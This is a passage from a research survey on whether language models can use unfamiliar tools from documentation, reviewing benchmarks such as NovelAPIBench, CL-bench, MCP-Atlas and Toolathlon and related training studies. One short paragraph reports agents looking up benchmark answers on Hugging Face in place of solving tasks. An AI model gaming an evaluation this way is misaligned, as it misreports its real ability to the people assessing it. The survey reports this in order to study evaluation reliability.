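Neither study shows which parts of a manual help the model. Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *NovelAPIBench* using functions from Python libraries, which are collections of reusable code. They compared library versions from before and after December 2023 to find new or changed functions, then wrote programming tasks that required them. They kept a task in a model's test only if that model failed it three times without documentation and a stronger model could solve it with documentation.

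This guards against memory more strictly than a release date does, because it checks what the model can do. It also means that the score without documentation is close to zero by design, and that all the tasks are known to be solvable. An answer passed only if the program ran and called the function as the reference solution did. The model had one attempt and saw no error messages.

The main results come from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small open model, on 1,670 tasks:

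| What the model saw about the function | Tasks solved (%) |
|---|---|
| Explanation of how it works | 3.2 |
| Name and parameters | 43.0 |
| Source code | 50.0 |
| Usage examples | 67.2 |
| Name, parameters and usage examples | 69.5 |
| All of the above | 71.4 |

A plain explanation of a function was almost useless on its own, most likely because it can leave out the exact name, which the model needs to call the function. Supplying only the name cut the share of tasks on which the model chose the wrong function from 83.1 to 41.9 per cent. Many calls then had bad arguments, and adding the parameters cut those errors from 19.4 to 6.6 per cent of tasks.

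In *NovelAPIBench*, examples were the most useful single part of the documentation for all six models tested, the largest of which had 32 billion parameters. This seems to contradict Hsieh and colleagues, who found that demonstrations added almost nothing when models also had manuals. But their demonstrations mostly showed other commands, and their manuals already contained some examples. The examples in *NovelAPIBench* showed the function the task required, including its name, arguments and format.

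This slightly weakens the operation premise. The fairest figure in the table for strictly zero-shot use by a small model is 43 or 50 per cent rather than 71.

Examples do not fully replace a description. *Learning API Functionality from Demonstrations for Tool-based Agents* (2025) tested five models on three datasets without documentation, and even the best models of the time had difficulty learning what a tool does from demonstrations alone. Models did better when the demonstrations spelled out the function calls, because this helped them fill in the parameters more accurately.

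An explicit list of parameters helped most when a function had changed. For new functions, adding the name and parameters to the examples made almost no difference (68.5 against 69.1 per cent). For functions that had existed in another form, adding them raised the score from 61.2 to 71.4 per cent. Liu and colleagues suggest that examples may not reveal what has changed. A model that learned the old version could easily miss the difference in a new example.

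The model also needed the right documentation. When a search engine picked five passages from a pool covering many functions, the score with full documentation fell from 71.4 to 51.0 per cent. Part of the loss remained even when the search found the right function. The search may have returned only some of that function's documentation, or the other passages may have distracted the model.

Training on some functions helped the model use documentation for others. On functions held out from training, the better of two training methods raised the model's score with documentation from 71.3 to 85.3 per cent. Without documentation, the trained model scored only 1.7 per cent, so its information about each new function came from the text in the context.

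### Longer manuals and harder jobs

Most of these tasks require only a few calls and a short passage from a manual. *CL-bench* (2026), by Dou, Zhang and colleagues, sets tasks closer to the work of someone who has to learn a whole binder of procedures. Experts wrote 500 sets of invented, altered or very obscure material that models could not have memorised. The material includes product manuals, software documentation and new programming languages, but also fictional legal systems and games. A model tested without the material solved less than one per cent of the tasks, which confirms that the material was needed.

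When given the material, ten leading models from late 2025 solved an average of 17.2 per cent of the tasks. GPT-5.1 did best, solving 23.7 per cent overall and 23.8 per cent of the tasks about carrying out procedures, the category nearest to tool use. The newer GPT-5.2 solved only 18.1 per cent overall. Later models may do much better, but the models tested were not weak, and several could already use ordinary tools well.

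The scoring accounts for much of the gap between these results and Deja's. Each task comes with an average of 16.6 yes-or-no checks, and an answer must pass them all. If a model passed each check with probability 0.9, and the checks were independent, it would solve

```
0.9^16.6 ≈ 0.17
```

or 17 per cent of the tasks, about the average that Dou and colleagues found. Real checks aren't independent, so this is only an illustration. It does show that a model may follow most of a manual and still fail nearly every job, if the job requires following all of it.

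Whether that all-or-nothing standard is too harsh depends on the tool, but it seems about right for a drone. In one task, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had the documentation of an invented system for delivery drones. The user wanted hazardous goods delivered urgently in gusting wind, and insisted on skipping the safety checks with `force_launch_override()`, a function that did not exist. The model correctly refused to use it and proposed a safe alternative. But the alternative left out `Safety_request_airspace()`, the call that the documentation required before a legal flight, and did not specify which drone to use or where to send it. The response passed two of the task's four checks.

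Dou and colleagues found that failed answers commonly ignored or misapplied part of the material, and often did both. GPT-5.1 ignored something relevant in 55.3 per cent of its failures and misused something in 61.5 per cent. More capable models ignored less, but misused the material about as often as the others. Scores also fell as the material grew longer. Hsieh and colleagues had seen this decline beyond 600 words, but it now begins at far greater lengths.

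A short manual can also leave the reader a lot to work out. *EsoLang-Bench* (2026) sets simple programming problems, such as sorting numbers, in deliberately strange languages. Brainfuck, for example, has only eight commands, each a single punctuation mark. A description of 80 to 140 lines covers each language completely, and one of the benchmark's creators solved most of the problems using only this text and a program that runs the code. But someone who knows what Brainfuck's eight commands do must still work out how to sort a list with them.

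*Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026) tested six coding agents, which are models set up to edit files and run programs, on problems in four of these languages. The agents could test their code freely and submit each answer up to three times. On average, Kimi K2.5 solved the fewest problems, at 11.3 per cent, and GPT-5.4 at its highest effort setting solved the most, at 99.7 per cent. The same six agents scored within seven points of each other on a well-known test of ordinary programming, so an agent's skill with familiar software is a poor guide to how well it will handle unfamiliar software.

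The strongest agents mostly wrote Python programs that generated Brainfuck instead of writing it directly. This let them name and reuse parts that are nearly impossible to keep track of in the raw code. GPT-5.4 solved 79 of 80 Brainfuck problems this way, but only 29 when Sharma and colleagues forbade it. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 64 to 27.

Sharma and colleagues then tried to teach the strategy to weaker agents in writing. With a written explanation, Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 12 of 80 problems, the same as before. When they added a small library of working helper code, with no solutions in it, Sonnet solved 64. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 gained almost nothing from either. Evidently, a model can be given a description of what to do and still be unable to do it. The robot's balance was a similar case, where an engineer had to build the skill into the tool itself.

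These languages are public, so the agents had probably read about them in training, and it is hard to say how new the languages were to them. Failing a test without documentation shows that a model needed the documentation for those tasks, but not that the tool was new to it. *LLM-Based FORM Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested models on FORM, a specialist algebra language used mainly by physicists. On one set of tasks, no model wrote a valid program without documentation, including one with 756 billion parameters. On another set, the largest models solved 37.5 to 46.9 per cent without documentation, and a strict check confirmed that they had some genuine competence. If the researchers had run only the first set, they might have concluded that the models knew no FORM at all.

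### How far this supports the operation premise

The weakest form of the premise, that some models can call some unfamiliar tools correctly from a description, is now hard to dispute. Models scored close to zero without the documentation and much higher with it, on both renamed commands and recent library functions. Memory can't explain the difference, because it was the same in both conditions.

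The more general claim holds only under certain conditions. The description has to be accurate, give exact names and parameters, and preferably include an example. The model has to receive it without too much irrelevant text, and must already have whatever skill the tool demands. The job must not depend on every line of a long manual. A greenhouse vent and many other everyday tools easily meet all of these conditions. The drone system had a good manual and a competent model, but failed because the job required following the whole manual.

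These experiments also leave out several things that matter for actuators. Nearly every request called for the tool, so the experiments didn't test whether a model makes needless calls. The manuals were all meant to be sufficient for using the tool, so none covered learning an undocumented tool by trial, which Hallinan and colleagues study. No test systematically reversed a convention, as a vent that works backwards would. The changed functions in *NovelAPIBench* come closest, and the model needed the details of those functions spelled out.

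The largest omission is the harm a mistake can do. In Deja's study a bad first attempt produced an error message, and in Sharma's it produced some output to debug. This feedback made the final scores much higher than first-attempt scores would have been. A vent's software can give such feedback only for mistakes it can detect, such as a bay number that doesn't exist. If the model opens the vents fully in a gale, the call is valid, the tool reports success, and the first sign of the error may be a broken vent. For tools like that, the relevant figure is the success rate on the first call. *NovelAPIBench* is the only one of these studies to combine a strict test of novelty with a single attempt at running code, and it covers small models and harmless Python functions.

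## Results on large collections of real tools

In most of the experiments so far, the model had a manual and a request that clearly called for what the manual described. But a model connected to someone's email, files and company database has dozens of tools. Most are irrelevant to any one request, and the user rarely says which to use. Researchers have built benchmarks from real MCP servers to test the operation premise under these conditions.

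Two early benchmarks, both from 2025, were fairly narrow. MCP-Universe has 231 tasks on 11 servers, and MCPMark has 127 tasks on five. In *The Tool Decathlon*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) point out that only a tenth of MCP-Universe's tasks involve more than one application, and that MCPMark's prompts are too detailed and include step-by-step plans. Their own benchmark, Toolathlon, and MCP-Atlas cover more applications and leave the planning to the model.

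### A task from MCP-Atlas

*MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Hertzberg and colleagues, 2026) gives one task in full. A user researching advertising wants the abstract of a 2024 paper by Jane Castleman. Of their own campaigns that started between 2015 and 2023, the user also wants the date and "locality" of the one with the highest engagement rate. The prompt mentions an "online database" but doesn't name the application that holds it.

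The model gets descriptions of 15 tools, and the reference solution uses three of them. One searches an archive of research papers, and the other two search and query Notion, an application for notes and databases. The other twelve are distractors, such as tools for reading Slack messages or looking up the owner of a web domain. Three of the distractors also belong to Notion, so it isn't enough to recognise the right application. In simplified form, the solution is:

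```
search_papers("jane castleman ad locality 2024")  -> abstract
notion_search("advertising")                      -> database identifier
notion_query(database identifier)                 -> campaigns, dates, localities
```

The model can't write the third call until the second call returns the identifier. Three campaigns tie for first place at 15 per cent, so a complete answer lists all three, although the user asked for one.

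Scale AI, the company that built the benchmark, published two models' answers to this task. GLM 4.5 found the abstract, then searched a store of saved facts for the campaigns, but the store held only information about a construction company. It replied that it couldn't find the data, without querying Notion. GPT-5 queried Notion and reported all three campaigns.

### How MCP-Atlas scores an answer

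The full MCP-Atlas benchmark has 1,000 tasks, which draw on 36 servers and 220 tools. Each task offers the model 10 to 25 tools and typically needs three to six calls. In about a third of the tasks, the right next call depends on what an earlier one returned. The prompts avoid naming tools or servers. All the tasks involve finding information rather than changing it, so the benchmark does not test the use of actuators.

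Bandi and colleagues score the final answer, whatever calls the model made to reach it. They divide the correct answer into separate factual claims. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then acts as judge and gives each claim a score of 1, 0.5 or 0:

```
coverage = (sum of claim scores) / (number of claims)

the answer passes if coverage ≥ 0.75
```

The advertising task has five claims: the paper's title, its abstract, the tie between campaigns, the three dates and the three localities. GLM 4.5 got the first two and failed with a coverage of 0.4. A model that reported only one of the tied campaigns might get half credit for the dates and localities, but it would still fail with a coverage of 0.6.

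An answer to a five-claim task can still pass with one fact completely wrong. That is much more lenient than the all-or-nothing scoring Dou and colleagues used for invented manuals. When Bandi and colleagues raised the threshold to 0.85, the best model's pass rate fell from 62.3 to 53.8 per cent, but the ranking of the models hardly changed. On a sample of 100 tasks, the judge agreed with the majority of three human annotators 78 per cent of the time, which seems low for claims that are supposed to be unambiguous.

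### Scores on MCP-Atlas in 2026

In the original results, Claude Opus 4.5 came first, passing 62.3 per cent of the tasks. GPT-5 passed 44.5 per cent and the older GPT-4o only 7.2 per cent. When Scale AI publicly released half of the tasks, it also listed Llama 4 Maverick, which passed 0.8 per cent. All of these models are broadly trained and had the same descriptions for each task, so neither broad training nor good descriptions can be enough.

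By June 2026, the top score on Scale AI's leaderboard was 83.6 per cent, but the test had changed in the meantime. In April the company upgraded the judge (its description of the method still names Gemini 2.5 Pro) and began retrying calls that failed because of a temporary fault. It also replaced a limit of 20 turns with a limit of 100 tool calls. It then scored the listed models again, which gives a rough idea of how much the new method added:

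| Model | Original pass rate (%) | Pass rate under the April 2026 method (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.3 | 69.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 54.1 | 70.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43.8 | 59.5 |
| o3-pro | 43.6 | 44.5 |

Some of the models' settings may also have changed, but Gemini 3 Pro's gain of 16 points suggests that part of the apparent inability to use tools came from the turn limit, temporary faults or the judge.

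Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 now leads with 88.1 per cent, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 87.2. Each score has a margin of error of about two points, so the models are effectively tied. The fairest comparison is with Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 70.3 per cent under the new method. On that basis, the best model's failure rate has fallen from 29.7 to 11.9 per cent, a large improvement but a smaller one than it appears from the headline scores.

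Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gives a pass rate of 85.8 per cent, which matches the leaderboard. It adds that the model's average coverage was 89.1 per cent, and infers that most of the remaining failures were partial. This may be true, but the average doesn't establish it. If `a` is the average coverage of the answers that passed and `b` that of the answers that failed, then

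```
0.858a + 0.142b = 0.891

a = 0.95  gives  b ≈ 0.53
a = 1     gives  b ≈ 0.23
```

So if the answers that passed were nearly perfect, the ones that failed must have missed most of the required facts.

### Why models failed

Bandi and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro identify the main cause of each task failure. The table gives the averages for 13 models under the original method.

| Main cause of failure | Share of failed tasks (%) |
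|---|---|
| Called no tools | 36.0 |
| Completed only part of the task | 25.8 |
| Gave a tool incorrect parameters | 14.2 |
| Made correct calls but gave a wrong final answer | 8.5 |
| Left out necessary calls | 6.5 |
| Skipped steps or misunderstood the task | 4.5 |
| Reasoned badly about the results, or made another logical error | 4.5 |

The most common failure was not calling any tools, although the tasks were designed to be impossible without them. Santillana's small models had the opposite problem and made unnecessary calls. Some models in this test may have asked the user a question first, which would count as a failure because the test has only one turn.

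It is harder to say how often models chose the wrong tool. Bandi and colleagues call choosing the wrong tool the most common tool-use failure when they discuss the advertising task, but their breakdown has no separate category for it. These cases must be included in the missing calls and partly completed tasks.

Incorrect parameters caused about one failure in seven overall, but roughly a quarter of failures in finance and coding, where tools often require an exact date format, stock symbol or command. Claude Opus 4.5 passed 71.5 per cent of the tasks about databases and other structured data, but 55.8 per cent of the coding tasks.

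Bandi and colleagues conclude that models struggle mainly to recognise that tools are needed and to persist until the job is done, rather than to use tools correctly. That fits the averages, but three of the 13 models passed fewer than one task in ten, and weak models may fail for different reasons from strong ones. Multiplying each model's failure rate by the share of its failures due to each cause gives the percentage of all tasks it failed for that reason. Gemini 2.5 Flash failed about 66 per cent of all tasks through mistakes in using tools, including not using any, compared with about 18 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5. Wrong final answers after correct calls made up about 5 per cent of tasks for Gemini and 4 per cent for Claude, so almost all of Claude's advantage came from making fewer mistakes with tools.

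### Tasks that change something

Toolathlon is more relevant to actuators because it includes tasks that require the model to change something. In one, the model must find students' homework in an email inbox, download their Python files and run each one. It then enters a grade in Canvas, a course management program, giving 10 if the code is correct and 0 if it is not. If a student has submitted several times, only the latest version counts.

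The benchmark has 108 tasks, 32 applications and 604 tools. For each task the model gets every tool on the servers involved, about 70 on average and 128 at most. The prompts are short and often vague, like those of real users. In one task, the model must update a company's records from job applicants' résumés, but the prompt doesn't specify a format, so the model has to look at the existing entries and copy their format.

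A script then checks the result, for example whether each student has the right grade. Li and colleagues filled many of the applications with realistic data beforehand, and each task took a graduate student four to six hours to build. Several applications were open-source programs running in isolated containers, which the researchers could reset after each attempt. The software actually carried out the actions, but a mistaken email never reached anyone.

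Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest score on the benchmark from *The Tool Decathlon* in October 2025, at 38.6 per cent. By March 2026, GPT-5.4 had reached 54.6 per cent on the leaderboard. In June the researchers released a final version, Toolathlon-Verified, after people reviewed the prompts, correct answers and checking scripts. Fixing faulty tasks may have raised scores by an unknown amount, so the newer results are not strictly comparable with the older ones.

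Anthropic reports 80.6 per cent for Claude Opus 5 on the new version. Each model in the table attempted every task three times, and the first results column gives the average success rate per attempt.

| Model | Version | Average attempt (%) | At least one of three (%) | All three (%) | Average turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Original | 38.6 | 51.9 | 20.4 | 20.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Verified | 79.9 | 88.0 | 71.3 | 20.4 |
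| Claude Opus 5 | Verified | 80.6 | 87.0 | 73.1 | 23.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Verified | 77.8 | 81.5 | 73.1 | 23.7 |

The newest model, Fable 5.1, scored slightly lower, partly because Anthropic tested it with its safety filters on. Four of its 324 attempts counted as failures because the filters ended them, and an older model did part or all of the work in another 11.

Anthropic ran these tests itself, and its figure for Opus 4.8 is higher than the 76.2 per cent on the researchers' leaderboard. Anthropic says the researchers' software recorded no actions in 11 of the 324 attempts behind the leaderboard figure, and the leaderboard counted these as failures. Leaving them out raises the figure to about 78.9 per cent, which accounts for most of the difference.

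Li and colleagues also looked at what went wrong in the original tests. All models made calls that returned errors, but those that did so more often were not significantly less successful overall. The researchers suggest that a model can learn how a tool works from error messages. Calling a nonexistent tool seemed to do more harm, but the leading models seldom did this. Depending on the model, roughly 15 to 35 per cent of attempts included a very long result, such as the full code of a web page, and most models did worse on those attempts. Extra reasoning didn't help GPT-5, which scored 30.6 per cent at its ordinary reasoning setting and 29.0 per cent at its high one.

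### Small errors over long tasks

The formula `p^k`, for `k` independent steps that each succeed with probability `p`, is harsh on tasks as long as Toolathlon's. With 20 steps,

```
p = 0.95:              0.95^20 ≈ 0.36

for 80% overall:       p = 0.8^(1/20) ≈ 0.989
```

A model that gets 95 per cent of steps right would finish only about 36 per cent of such tasks. To finish 80 per cent, it would need to get about 98.9 per cent of steps right. Toolathlon's scores fall in this range. If each turn is one step, this simple calculation implies a success rate per turn of about 95.4 per cent for Sonnet 4.5 and 99.1 per cent for Opus 5. An improvement that would be hard to notice in a test of single calls could therefore double the number of long tasks completed.

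The results fit badly with the assumption that every task is equally difficult and all attempts are independent. Under that assumption, Sonnet 4.5 would have succeeded three times in a row on `0.386^3`, or about 6 per cent, of tasks, but it did so on 20.4 per cent. For Opus 5, the predicted figure is 52 per cent and the actual figure is 73.1 per cent. Opus 5 solved 79 of the 108 tasks every time and 15 some of the time, and it never solved the other 14. Most of its failures therefore came from tasks it failed consistently rather than from random slips.

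Task length also mattered less than the formula predicts. Li and colleagues sorted the tasks into three equal groups by the average number of turns models took. Success was generally lower in the groups with more turns, but Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 did better on the longest group than on the middle one. The researchers suspect that models often stopped before exploring enough. If so, the number of turns is a poor measure of difficulty, because tasks that models give up on early will count as short.

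Models can also correct some of their mistakes. On MCP-Atlas, Bandi and colleagues found that a successful call immediately followed about 60 per cent of the calls that returned an error. Let `e` be the chance of an error at each step and `r` the chance of recovering from it:

```
P(finishing k steps) = (1 - e(1 - r))^k

e = 0.05, r = 0.6, k = 20:   0.98^20 ≈ 0.67
```

Recovery at that rate would raise the completion rate from 36 to 67 per cent, even if the model made mistakes just as often. This estimate is optimistic for actuators because it assumes that a corrected mistake does no damage. The 60 per cent figure also leaves out errors that the tool can't detect, such as a wrong grade in Canvas.

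### How new the tools and the tasks were

Neither benchmark was designed to test unfamiliar tools. The applications include Google Calendar, GitHub, Wikipedia and Slack, and models have probably read a lot about most of them. Bandi and colleagues chose stable, well-documented servers, while Li and colleagues repaired faulty servers and wrote some themselves. Neither team reports a test with the descriptions removed or the tools renamed, so we can't tell how much the models relied on the descriptions they were given rather than on what they already knew.

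The scores are therefore better evidence that models can handle many tools and long tasks than that they can use new tools. A single model can pick the right tools from among dozens, in 32 applications, and often keep a task going for more than 20 turns. That is most of what an office needs if it connects a model to software it already has. The results are weaker evidence for the grower's home-made vent program. They make it less likely that the model would overlook the program in a long list of tools, but the evidence that it could follow an unfamiliar description still comes from the smaller experiments with renamed commands and new library functions.

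Half of the tasks in MCP-Atlas are public, along with their answers, and most models score higher on that half, probably because it is easier. In Scale AI's results, GPT-5.4 scored 75.4 per cent on the public tasks and 70.6 per cent overall. Since the two halves are the same size, it must have scored 65.8 per cent on the private tasks. Having seen the answers could also explain a gap of almost ten points. But Claude Opus 4.5 has a gap of about seven points, and Scale AI had already tested that model when it released the public tasks, so its gap probably doesn't come from having seen the answers.

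An agent with a search tool can also look for the answers during the test. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor et al., 2026) reports that an inspection of logs from many agent benchmarks, aided by language models, found agents searching for the benchmark on the website Hugging Face instead of solving the task. MCP-Atlas limits which internet addresses its tools can reach, which should make this harder.

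Models that score high on these two benchmarks can score much lower on other collections of real applications. AutomationBench, from the software company Zapier, puts a model in a simulated company with 47 applications. The model has to search for the right functions, make dozens of calls that depend on each other, and follow several layers of company policy. It passes a task only if every check on the final state succeeds. On a private set of tasks, Anthropic reports 31.4 per cent for Claude Fable 5.1 and 26.9 per cent for Claude Opus 5. Both models pass more than 85 per cent of MCP-Atlas. The longer tasks, the policies and the stricter scoring are more likely causes of such a large gap than unfamiliar software, because Slack and Google's office programs appear in both tests.

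## Whether the ability comes from pretraining or from training on tools

The models that lead these benchmarks were pretrained on a great deal of text, but their developers also trained them to use tools, often many. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that the training tasks for a model named Beam (apparently the Beam in Deja's study) gave it access to 1,107 different tools, about 62 at a time. When a model like this operates an unfamiliar vent, the ability might come from pretraining or from training on other tools.

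Where the ability comes from matters mainly for the premise that broad knowledge gives pretrained models an ability narrow systems lack. If practice with tools fully explained the ability, a developer could get much the same result by giving a narrow system the same practice.

### What each explanation predicts

Pretraining text contains many manuals alongside code that follows them, so a model could learn from it how a tool's description relates to a correct call. If the ability comes mostly from this broad pretraining, models should be able to use tools from their descriptions before any tool training, and tool training would mainly teach them the layout of a call.

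Tool training might instead teach a general skill of reading tool descriptions and writing tool calls. If so, models without this training should do badly even with tools whose purpose they understand, and models with it should be able to use tools quite unlike those they were trained on.

Models may instead rely on familiar names. A model that sees a function named `get_weather` can guess that it takes a city, whatever the description contains. If models mostly do this, meaningless names should ruin performance even when the description is complete, and changing the description should make little difference. Models could learn these names in pretraining or in tool training, so this explanation is mainly an alternative to the idea that models use descriptions at all.

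Another stage of training, instruction tuning, comes between pretraining and tool training. *Are Humans Evolved Instruction Followers?* (2026) explains that a model fresh from pretraining can do new tasks from a few examples but can't follow arbitrary instructions. Developers fix this by training the model on many pairs of instructions and good responses, after which it can often do kinds of tasks it hasn't seen. Using a tool from its description is partly a matter of following instructions, so comparing a raw pretrained model with a finished product could lead researchers to credit tool training with gains that came from instruction tuning.

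### Models with little or no practice

Luo, Gema and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Training Large Language Models for Tool-Use Without Demonstrations*, gave Meta's Llama 3 models a calculator, a Wikipedia search and a translator, with a short description of each tool but no demonstrations. The researchers had not yet trained the models on tools, although Meta's instruction tuning may have included some tool use. The table shows the accuracy of the eight-billion-parameter version, which reasoned step by step in both conditions.

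| Questions | No tools (%) | Tools available (%) |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general trivia) | 77.5 | 75.0 |
| GSM8K (school maths problems) | 63.2 | 58.4 |
| NQ-Open (real Google searches) | 41.1 | 38.3 |
| PopQA (obscure subjects) | 31.6 | 33.1 |

The model could call tools, and they helped on some problems. In one, a patient had to pay for a cast, a half-hour visit, pills and parking. Without the calculator, the model calculated the visit as $45, although the rate was $300 an hour, and got a total of $477. With the calculator, it wrote the right formula and got $482. But across all the maths problems, having the tools made the model less accurate. They improved accuracy only on PopQA, where the model was least likely to know the answer already.

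The version with 70 billion parameters called tools much more often. On a separate set of maths problems, its accuracy rose from 45.8 to 75.1 per cent, but the first figure is misleadingly low, because the model scored 66.0 per cent with a simpler prompt and no tools. Luo and colleagues suspect that the answer format they required lowered the first score. On trivia, the model's accuracy fell from 88.8 to 77.7 per cent.

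So the prediction from pretraining is half right. Models can call described tools without much practice, but they are bad at predicting when a call will help. Hsieh and colleagues' test with renamed cloud commands gives some further support for the first point, because the manuals also helped text-davinci-002 a great deal. OpenAI released that model in 2022, before the company offered function calling, so it probably had little or no tool training, though it was trained on plenty of code.

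In *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a clearer case of a tool doing harm. They gave two vision-language models, Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL, a tool to crop and enlarge part of an image. Both models supported function calling in general, but only Qwen3-VL had been explicitly trained with this tool. The table shows their average accuracy on six benchmarks. In the middle condition, the model got the tool's description but could not run the tool.

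| Model | No tool (%) | Description only (%) | Tool available (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL (not trained on the tool) | 48.4 | 42.6 | 42.2 |
| Qwen3-VL (trained on the tool) | 53.0 | 40.0 | 61.2 |

Qwen2.5-VL lost 6.2 points when it had the tool, and Qwen3-VL gained 8.2. Qwen2.5-VL lost almost as much, 5.8 points, when it was offered the tool but couldn't run it, so evidently a tool's description alone can distract a model from a question it would otherwise have answered correctly. Offering a tool and then blocking it is artificial, though, and Qwen3-VL lost even more in that condition, perhaps because it was used to relying on the tool.

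Practice with the tool may not explain the whole difference between the models, because Qwen3-VL is also the stronger model and its developers changed much else between the two versions. But the Qwen2.5-VL result shows that a model can perform worse with a working tool and a description of it than without them. This is directly relevant to the argument that a new tool immediately widens what a broad model can do.

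### What practice adds

Ma and colleagues then trained both models by reinforcement, on about 15,000 picture questions with the cropping tool available. They compared accuracy with and without the tool throughout the training and analysed the gap, `G`:

```
G = (accuracy with the tool) - (accuracy without it)

  = (share of questions the model gets right only with the tool)
    - (share it gets right only without the tool)
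```

They split each of these shares again by whether the model had called the tool. This separates the effect of using the tool from the effect of having its description in the context.

Both models improved a good deal, but mostly at answering questions without the tool. By the researchers' measure, changes in the effect of the tool made up only 30 per cent of the total change for Qwen2.5-VL and 22 per cent for Qwen3-VL. After training, Qwen2.5-VL scored 63.6 per cent without the tool, and when Ma and colleagues repeated the training with no tool, it scored 64.4 per cent. Someone who compared only the scores with the tool, before and after training, would have mistaken most of the improvement for better tool use.

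Training mainly made the tool less harmful. The tool's description distracted Qwen2.5-VL less, and Qwen3-VL made fewer calls that turned a right answer into a wrong one. Neither model got much better at using the tool on questions it still couldn't answer without it. The researchers examined 199 persistent failures of Qwen2.5-VL. In 100 of them the model hadn't called the tool, though it should have in 82. In the other 99 it had called the tool. It cropped the wrong part of the picture in 52 of these, and in 37 more it answered wrongly even though the crop showed what it needed.

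Luo and colleagues also found that training changed how often a model called tools more than how well it used them. They trained the smaller Llama model only on its own correct answers that had used a tool. It then called tools on 67.0 per cent of trivia questions, up from 14.5 per cent, and its accuracy fell from 75.8 to 65.9 per cent. When they mixed in correct answers that had used no tool, the model called tools on only 6.6 per cent of the questions and its accuracy rose to 75.9 per cent. *Hammer*, a 2024 paper on a family of small tool-calling models, reported a similar problem. Training that made the models better at choosing functions made them worse at noticing that no function fitted, so *Hammer* added 7,500 examples in which the right response was to call nothing.

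### Practice on some tools and success with others

Training a model on some tools may not help it use others, but two projects from 2023 gave early reasons to think it can. ToolLLM, by Qin and colleagues, and Gorilla, by Patil and colleagues, both fine-tuned Llama models to call large numbers of programming interfaces. According to a comparison in *Live API-Bench*, ToolLLM's dataset has 126,486 examples and 16,464 tools, and Gorilla's has 1,645 tools. ToolLLM kept some tools, and some whole categories of tools, out of training. Its model could still use them, and performed about as well as ChatGPT overall. Gorilla trained its model with documentation in the prompt, and the model could then adapt when the documentation changed.

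These results showed that a model trained to use some tools can also use tools it wasn't trained on. They can't show that the training created this ability, because both projects started from a pretrained model, which might already have had it. As Luo and colleagues point out, both projects also used more advanced models such as ChatGPT to write training examples, so some of the skill may have come from those models.

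Later comparisons were less encouraging, because extra specialisation in tools did not guarantee better results on another benchmark. In the tests that accompanied *Hammer*, the tool-calling model xLAM-7B came first of three specialised models on three benchmarks and last on the other two. *Getting the Parameters Right* (2026) compares four open models specialised in tool use with the general-purpose Qwen3-8B. Qwen3-8B did best of the five on a well-known function-calling benchmark, with 53.9 per cent of calls exactly right. On tasks where one call feeds another, none of the five scored above 10.8 per cent, while a version of Qwen3-8B that the researchers had trained reached 38.8 per cent. Qwen3-8B has its own function-calling format, so it is not an example of a model without tool training.

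Models carry over formatting habits from tool training. In *Enhancing Tool Calling in LLMs with the International Tool Calling Dataset* (2026), the specialised model watt-tool-8B scored 88.3 for choosing the right tools and 74.3 for calling them correctly, but only 5.5 per cent of its answers had the required format. The test required written reasoning as well as calls, but the model kept writing only the calls, as it had presumably learned to do. *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents* (2026) tests this kind of dependence by offering the same actions through tools with different names and structures. Performance varied widely between versions that could reach exactly the same results. If a developer tests a model only on the format it trained with, part of the score may reflect familiarity with that format.

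The training method also matters. *MATCH* (2026) cites earlier work in which models trained to imitate correct solutions generalised poorly to unseen tools and unfamiliar arguments. Reinforcement from the results of real calls is now a common alternative, but it doesn't remove the problem. In the failed examples that Lv and colleagues print, both the imitation-trained and reinforcement-trained versions of their model called an old tool after a new one had replaced it.

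*Toolcompass* offers a possible reason. After standard reinforcement training, a model's internal representations of tool calls clustered mainly by application, and much less by what the calls did. Learning to delete a calendar entry should help a model delete a file in a storage program, but it may help very little if the model represents deleting the entry mainly as a calendar action. *Toolcompass* therefore trains the model to represent calls that do the same thing in similar ways.

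Another approach, described in *Teaching LLMs to Learn Tool Trialing and Execution through Environment Interaction*, is to train a model to make trial calls before it solves the task. The improvement over training on correct solutions alone was largest on problems with unfamiliar tools. Part of what the model carries over to new tools is a habit of finding out how they work, rather than skill in reading descriptions.

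For picture tools, *OpenVisTool* (2026) reports that training in five subject areas improved results on benchmarks from other areas. A version of the model trained on the same budget but without any examples of tool use did worse than every version that had them, so extra training alone does not explain the whole gain. These results show transfer to new subjects, but not necessarily to new tools.

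In *Tool-R0* (2026), a model trains itself to use tools without any outside examples. One copy of the model invents tool-calling tasks and another tries to solve them. This raised the average score of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct from about 24.9 to 47.8. A smaller model, with half a billion parameters, reached only 30.6 after the same training. No person or stronger model supplied the solutions, so the improvement must have drawn heavily on what the models already had. *Tool-R0* describes this as eliciting latent ability.

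This fits well with the idea that pretraining supplies most of the knowledge and tool training makes it usable. But Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct had already been instruction-tuned, possibly on data that included tool calls, so the "zero data" in the paper's title refers only to the new training.

### How much depends on names

Results with held-out tools would be less impressive if models relied only on names, because most real tools have names that reveal what they do. *Hammer* shows that this concern is real, since the performance of a small tool-trained model dropped sharply when the names were hidden.

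"Hammer: Robust Function-Calling for On-Device Language Models via Function Masking" suggests that tool training can teach a model what to expect from a name. If a parameter named `timeout` always took a whole number of seconds in training, a model may keep sending numbers when a new tool requires text such as "10s". To prevent this, the researchers replaced function and parameter names with random strings during training, both in the tool definitions and in the correct answers. They also moved randomised default values into the descriptions. The model could then find the right function only by its description. A Hammer model trained this way lost much less accuracy when the test names were random. So models' heavy reliance on names comes partly from how developers train them, and developers can reduce it.

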